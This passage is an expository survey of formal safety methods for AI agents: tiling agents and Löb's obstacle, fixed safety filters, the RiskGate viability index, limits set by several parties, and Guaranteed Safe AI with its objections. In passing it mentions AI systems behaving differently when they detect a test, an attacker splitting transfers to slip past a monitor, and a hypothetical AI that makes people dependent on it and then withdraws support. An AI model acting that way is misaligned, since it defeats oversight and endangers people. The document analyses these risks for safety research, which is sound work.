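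A₁ may be safe despite the obstacle. If T proves only true statements, A₁ and all its successors of the same kind will stay in B. A person who trusts T can approve the whole chain, but A₀ can't justify that trust within T.

### Ways around the obstacle

One solution is to give A₀ a stronger theory, consisting of T and the assumption that whatever T proves is true. A₀ can then approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can't approve another agent that uses T, so each generation has to reason in a weaker theory than the last, even though self-improvement is supposed to produce better reasoners. An agent that starts with 100 layers of such assumptions uses them up after 100 successors.

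Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a technique called parametric polymorphism, which lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains an unspecified number κ, and an agent has to prove that the system will stay in B for κ steps. If a statement is provable for κ steps, the theory lets the agent infer only that it is true for κ − 1 steps. So if A₁ acts only on proofs for κ steps, A₀ can count on κ − 1 safe steps after the handover. A₀'s own step brings the total back to κ, so A₀ can approve A₁, and A₁ can approve its own successor in the same way. However, no agent can prove that the system will stay in B forever, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard the underlying puzzle as only partly solved.

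Too much trust in successors causes another problem, known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point, but may wait if it can prove that its successor will ensure it gets pressed. If every agent fully trusts the next one, they may all wait, and the button is never pressed. A deadline prevents this, as it does for legal duties.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

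This work is unfinished. The *Tiling Agents* topic page on LessWrong, a discussion site, lists later attempts, including one called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. High confidence in each successor doesn't guarantee the whole chain, because small risks compound over many replacements just as they do over many steps.

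Engineers can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the safety filter fixed. The agent may rewrite its planner, but every action still has to pass the same filter. If the filter uses a finite table of the viability kernel, A₀ can prove in T that any successor whose actions pass through the filter will stay in the kernel. The proof concerns only the table and the filter's code. It doesn't depend on what the successor can prove, so Löb's theorem doesn't block it.

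Antahkarana also uses a fixed judge, but to choose between new versions of the system. The judge accepts a version only if external tests show a real gain in accuracy and the version survives simulated attacks. In one trial, a small model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, and the judge rejected a candidate that had only become more confident. Such tests don't prove that a new version will stay in B, so the filter on actions is still necessary.

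A fixed filter can't improve along with the agent. If the agent gains a new tool, the table may leave out transitions that the tool makes possible, and someone has to recompute it. Replacing the filter brings back the original problem, because the new one needs either a person's approval or a proof in a stronger theory.

Critics doubt that the obstacle matters much in practice, since engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs despite the undecidability results. Defenders of the research reply that an agent might modify itself a billion times, so each change would need a tiny probability of error. They doubt that anything short of formal proof could make errors that rare.

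## Proposals for general AI systems: viability governance, shared limits and Guaranteed Safe AI

The methods described so far mostly fit one kind of system, such as a car or an agent with a known list of tools. Three recent proposals aim to cover AI systems in general. One monitors statistics of an agent's behaviour, another combines the limits set by everyone with authority over the agent, and the third requires a proof of safety based on a model of the world. They differ in how they define a state, which sets they intersect, and whether they prove that a system can stay inside the resulting set.

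### An index of viability

An agent can stay within its permissions while its behaviour slowly changes, for instance after a model update or as attackers learn what it lets through. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose the Agent Viability Framework to detect such changes and describe RiskGate, software that implements it. They take their concepts from Aubin's viability theory and most of their examples from finance.

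Their "behavioural state" has seven entries. Two are the distributions of recent transaction outcomes and recent tool calls. Two more measure how far each distribution has moved from a reference distribution, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. The other three are the gap in treatment between customer groups, a stability score for the program that adjusts the thresholds, and the thresholds themselves.

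The "viability space", V, is the set of behavioural states that satisfy three constraints. Each constraint has a margin, which is positive when the constraint holds and can't exceed 1:

- The safety margin is (threshold − divergence) / threshold, using the smaller result of the two distributions.
- The fairness margin is (limit − largest gap between groups) / limit.
- The stability margin is (limit − stability score) / limit.

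The viability index is a weighted average of the margins, with any margin below −1 counted as −1:

index = 0.5 × safety + 0.3 × fairness + 0.2 × stability.

In one example, an agent screens loan applications. After 50 applications, the divergence is 0.003 bits against a threshold of 0.085. The gap between groups in how often the system blocks applicants is 2.6 percentage points against a limit of 25, and the stability score is 0.5 against a limit of 3. The margins are 0.082/0.085 = 0.965, 0.224/0.25 = 0.896 and 2.5/3 = 0.833, so the index is 0.482 + 0.269 + 0.167 = 0.918.

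The system's block rate for minority applicants then rises steadily from 12% to 38%, while the rate for everyone else stays at 12%. The table shows what happens if nobody intervenes.

| Applications | Gap in block rates | Fairness margin | Index | Inside V? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.6 points | 0.896 | 0.918 | yes |
| 200 | 10.4 points | 0.584 | 0.823 | yes |
| 300 | 15.6 points | 0.376 | 0.760 | yes |
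| 500 | 26.0 points | −0.040 | 0.634 | no |

At 500 applications the system has left V, but the index still looks healthy. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge this and classify each state by its worst margin instead of by the index. If the trend continued until the gap reached 50 points, the fairness margin would count as −1. If the other margins stayed the same, the index would then level off at about 0.35 and never reach zero, however unfair the system became.

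To warn of failures in advance, the framework also fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and extends it to zero. At 300 applications it predicts that the index will reach zero after 1,219 more, but the fairness constraint fails after 181. Marín and Chaudhary call the prediction conservative because the index can't reach zero before some constraint fails. But that makes it an upper bound on the time left, when a cautious prediction would be a lower bound, so the warning may come too late. In their example, the system intervenes at 300 applications because of a separate target for the gap between groups.

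### Stopping as the way to stay viable

V is an intersection of constraints, and Marín and Chaudhary never reduce it to its viability kernel. They define an automatic controller that may keep the thresholds, tighten them or stop the agent. They prove that if stopped states also count as acceptable, the kernel is not empty, because the controller can stop the agent at the edge of V.

Baheri and Wei's certificate for tool-using agents relied on the same assumption about halting, but they also bounded how much the agent could safely do before it halted. Marín and Chaudhary's theorem, which they describe as deliberately weak, would hold even if every running agent soon had to stop. It also assumes that stopping is acceptable, which it wouldn't be for an agent with an erasure request to finish. They assume, but do not prove, the stronger claim that an agent can keep running inside V, which would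 require tightening to counteract drift quickly enough. They have not measured the rate of tightening or of drift, and they give no transition model for computing the kernel.

There are reasons to doubt the assumption. Tightening a threshold shrinks V, and the kernel of a smaller set lies inside the kernel of the larger one. Tightening can therefore help only if blocking more actions changes how the agent behaves. It can also push the system out of V immediately. With a divergence of 0.06, lowering the threshold from 0.085 to 0.05 reduces the safety margin from 0.29 to −0.2, even though the agent has done nothing. Stricter thresholds may also increase unfairness. Marín and Chaudhary themselves describe a loop in which sparse data about a group leads to strict thresholds, which block more actions, and the thresholds then stay strict.

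They do prove, more narrowly, that when RiskGate evaluates an action in several stages, no later stage can allow an action that an earlier one has blocked. The proof covers a single decision and doesn't show that the next state will have an acceptable action. They leave a proof for simultaneous evaluations to later work.

The behavioural state also omits facts that affect what may happen next. In another example, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to one account, each just below the $5,000 threshold for approval by a second person. The index hardly moves from 0.913. An agent that had sent the first four transfers to four different accounts could have the same behavioural state, although its next transfer would not raise the same suspicion. RiskGate therefore needs a separate program that examines sequences of actions. This program looks for at least three transfers to one account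 that are each below the approval threshold but together above it. The third transfer already fits this pattern, but in the example the program blocks only the fifth, after $19,200 has gone.

The rewards and penalties used to learn the thresholds would also need testing. The learning program receives a reward of 1.5 for blocking an anomaly and 0.5 for allowing a normal action, and penalties of 1 for missing an anomaly and 2 for a false alarm. If an action has an even chance of being an anomaly, blocking and allowing it both have an expected reward of −0.25, so blocking is better only when an anomaly is more likely than not. Marín and Chaudhary present these values as cautious, but they are not especially cautious for fraud detection.

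No measurements of RiskGate's performance are available yet. The loan and transfer examples apply the equations to assumed numbers. Marín and Chaudhary also check the design against 11 published case studies of agent failures and rate its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. They leave detection rates, false alarms and comparisons with other systems to later work.

### When several parties set the limits

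The constraints in RiskGate come from whoever operates it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, considers agents that answer to more than one party. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, under a mandate the principal can revoke. The owner and the principal may differ, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer. A third party, the delegator, may assign the agent a particular task.

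Ferreira mainly considers assistants that accompany a person all day and decide for themselves when to act. Suppose such an assistant notices a critical warning from a system at work, messages about a school event, and a health alert because its user hasn't moved for hours. It has to choose whether to interrupt, ask, wait, pass the matter to someone else or deliberately do nothing. It represents the outside world, its own condition and an estimate of its user's condition. The unit of analysis is an episode, which resembles a history more than a single state.

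The theory allows only actions within the hard limits of every party with authority over the agent. Each party can therefore rule out an action, and no party can waive another's limit. For example, if an employer forbids the agent to send work data to outside services and its user forbids interruptions during a medical appointment, the agent can satisfy both limits by doing nothing.

A duty can conflict with a prohibition. Suppose a customer requires a report of every outage within an hour, and the vendor forbids sending any report without an engineer's approval. If no engineer is available during that hour, the agent can't meet both limits. Ranking the limits, as a rulebook does for traffic rules, would let the agent choose, but the lower-ranked limit would no longer be hard. Asking the parties to resolve the conflict is better, provided that the agent asks while there is still time, so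 it has to detect that it is about to leave the joint kernel.

Revoking a mandate can cause a similar problem by changing the allowed set mid-task. An assistant that has booked a traveller's outward flight but not the return may lose its authority to finish or cancel the trip. The parties would need to agree in advance which steps the agent may still take to wind up its work.

Ferreira also restricts learning to permitted updates, so an assistant can adapt to its user only within authorised bounds. Learning is a kind of transition, and if no permitted update can alter a hard limit, the limits stay the same whatever the agent learns. Their effect may still change if they depend on something the agent estimates. For example, if a rule forbids interrupting the user when she is overwhelmed, and the assistant learns to class fewer moments as overwhelming, it will interrupt her more often.

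Ferreira provides an evaluation framework and proposed test scenarios for the theory, but reports no empirical results and doesn't claim to describe any particular implementation.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Makers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power plants have to meet strict safety standards before their products go into use. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of comparably dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees too. Its 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests alone can't provide such guarantees, because a system will meet situations and adversaries that its testers didn't think of, and might behave differently if it detects a test.

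Guaranteed Safe AI has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against the specification using the world model.

A state here is a state of the world, described in enough detail to express the specification. For each state s and action a, the world model gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set contains more than one distribution when the probabilities are uncertain. This set holds more information than Post(s, a), which records only the possible next states. Baheri and Wei's confidence sets are a small example of such a model.

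The specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy, which is the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

Suppose a specification is meant to exclude U, the set of states in which a chemical tank has burst. The number could be the lowest probability, over everything the world model allows, that the policy keeps the world out of U for the next n steps. Requiring at least 0.999 limits the risk of a burst tank during that period to 0.1%. An engineer could exclude other disasters in the same way, and the allowed set would be the states outside all the excluded sets.

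The verifier checks only one policy, so it doesn't have to compute the viability kernel of this set. If that policy provably avoids U for ever, the states it reaches are viable, as with the verified fallback manoeuvre for automated cars.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This makes proofs easier, but the specification must then require that the system can still reach the safe mode when the period ends. They recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, and providing a backup controller for systems that can't simply switch off, such as a moving car.

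"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide, but it doesn't prove closure for any particular system. Its 11 levels of verifier range from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read and check. The paper treats only the top three as strong enough.

### Boundaries around living things

Engineers can list the disasters to exclude for a chemical plant, but a general AI system needs a broader description of unacceptable states of the world. Before the 2024 paper, Dalrymple had suggested forbidding AI systems to violate the boundaries of living things, an idea he took from the researcher Andrew Critch. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a LessWrong post, collects his statements about it. In one, he calls this aim much less ambitious than "human values".

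The formal version uses Markov blankets. A Markov blanket around part of a system is a set of variables that separates it from the rest, so that anyone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) applies this to living things such as cells, people and nations. It divides the world into the living thing's inside, its boundary and its environment. The boundary has an active part (roughly, actions), through which the inside affects the environment, and a passive part (roughly, perceptions), through which the environment affects the inside.

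Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how much information bypasses them. He calls the leak from the environment to the inside infiltration, and the leak in the other direction exfiltration. Infiltration in a single step is the information that the present environment gives about the next state of the inside and its actions, beyond what the present inside, actions and perceptions reveal. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room. If a person's next thoughts depend on the result even though nothing they have perceived reveals it, the infiltration is one bit. If they have seen the coin, it is zero, because the result is part of their perceptions.

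Critch uses "boundary" to mean a part of the world, such as a cell membrane or a person's skin, which some of the variables in each state describe. The allowed set, which some people call the boundary set, is instead a collection of states of the whole system. A specification could connect the two by allowing only states in which the AI system has violated nobody's boundary.

But no single state shows how much infiltration has occurred, because infiltration depends on the probabilities of different histories. A specification in Guaranteed Safe AI can still refer to infiltration, since the specification takes the whole policy and world model as inputs. To express the same rule as a set of states, an engineer would have to add a variable that records violations.

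Infiltration is also an imperfect measure of harm. A lie can harm someone without increasing infiltration, because it reaches them through perception. Some boundary crossings are harmless. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each opens in accordance with its own way of making decisions, the exchange crosses their boundaries without violating them. A specification would therefore need to model how people make decisions, including when they consent.

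Even a perfect version of the rule would not cover every harm. According to an explanation of Dalrymple's plan quoted in the compilation, it would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary. A commenter there objects that surgeons rightly cross their patients' boundaries, and the post's author replies that surgery does not violate the boundaries of a patient who consents.

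In the commenter's other, more difficult example, an AI system automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, although the system has crossed nobody's boundary. The author replies that if the system had promised to support people, breaking that promise would be a kind of theft. That doesn't help if the system promised nothing. A specification could instead address the earlier change that made people's survival no longer viable without the system's cooperation, because no action of their own could keep them alive.

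In an appendix to their 2024 paper, which doesn't rely on boundaries, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm based on cause and effect. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default value for what would be normal. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. With a default of 0.7, a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.5 causes harm if another would have left them at 0.6. A treatment that leaves them at 0.8 causes no harm, even if another would have left them at 0.9, because 0.8 is above the default.

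The result depends heavily on the default. In the economy example, withdrawing the AI system's support causes harm if the default is life with that support, but not if the default is whatever happens when the system does nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model would be challenging.

### Objections to the guarantees

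A proof about a world model guarantees little about the world if the model is wrong. Weather, economies and human behaviour may be too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. For instance, if the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a specification proved for 1,000 steps will hold in reality with probability at least 0.90, but someone still has to justify the 1 in 10,000 figure.

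When people are too complicated to predict, the model can include a range of possible behaviour and require safety under all of it. A wider range leaves fewer viable states, as it does with other drivers in traffic.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a planner can know enough to find one plan that works without knowing enough to verify it, because verification requires a model that covers all the plan's relevant effects, including side effects the planner had no reason to predict.

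Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can do so completely enough for a guarantee.

Critics of formal verification give the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to a remote database server and happens to trigger an undiscovered bug. To prove that the program could never do this, a verifier would need an accurate model of the server, including the bug. Proving that a new piece of DNA is harmless would require a similarly accurate model of human biology.

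Some supporters answer that engineers should design the server so that they can prove it secure, rather than try to prove every other program harmless. This is more manageable and avoids the undecidability of checking arbitrary programs. But it leaves existing systems exposed until someone replaces them, and nobody can redesign the human body this way.

Harm is also hard to specify. A chatbot should never give harmful advice, but whether advice is harmful depends on the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. An easily measured proxy for harm may work in ordinary situations and fail when a capable system optimises for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

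Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem but say that most other approaches share it, since they also need a formal statement of what a system should aim for. They require a specification to have a maximum that a system can at least in principle reach, so that the system has less reason to keep pushing for more. They also suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two versions conflict.

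For many tasks a narrow specification is enough, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain pathogens, that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that AI hardware works only in a permitted place. A device can usually meet such a specification by refusing a request.

The final objection is that proofs take too much work. Proving even simple properties of ordinary software has traditionally taken a lot of specialist effort, and neural networks are harder to analyse than most programs. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work, and AI systems have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2024. People don't have to trust the system that finds a proof, because a few hundred lines of code can be enough to check the proof.

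Faster proof search cannot show that a neural network is always safe if the network behaves dangerously on even a few possible inputs. The verifier can instead check each output before it takes effect, or engineers can replace parts of the network with ordinary code. When a full proof is infeasible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. They also expect costs to fall because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods for new systems.

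### Narrow versions by 2026

Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme at the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to develop his version of the approach. Other researchers had published working examples of the same three-part design by 2026, though for much narrower problems.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi's travel contract fits this design, with the tool descriptions as the world model, the clauses as the specification and the proof checker as the verifier. Baheri and Wei's method also fits, with the confidence sets as the world model and the risk budget as the specification.

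Neither needs a general definition of harm or a model of society. In both, the agent can also avoid breaking a rule by doing nothing, an option that an AI system running a power grid or treating patients would often lack.
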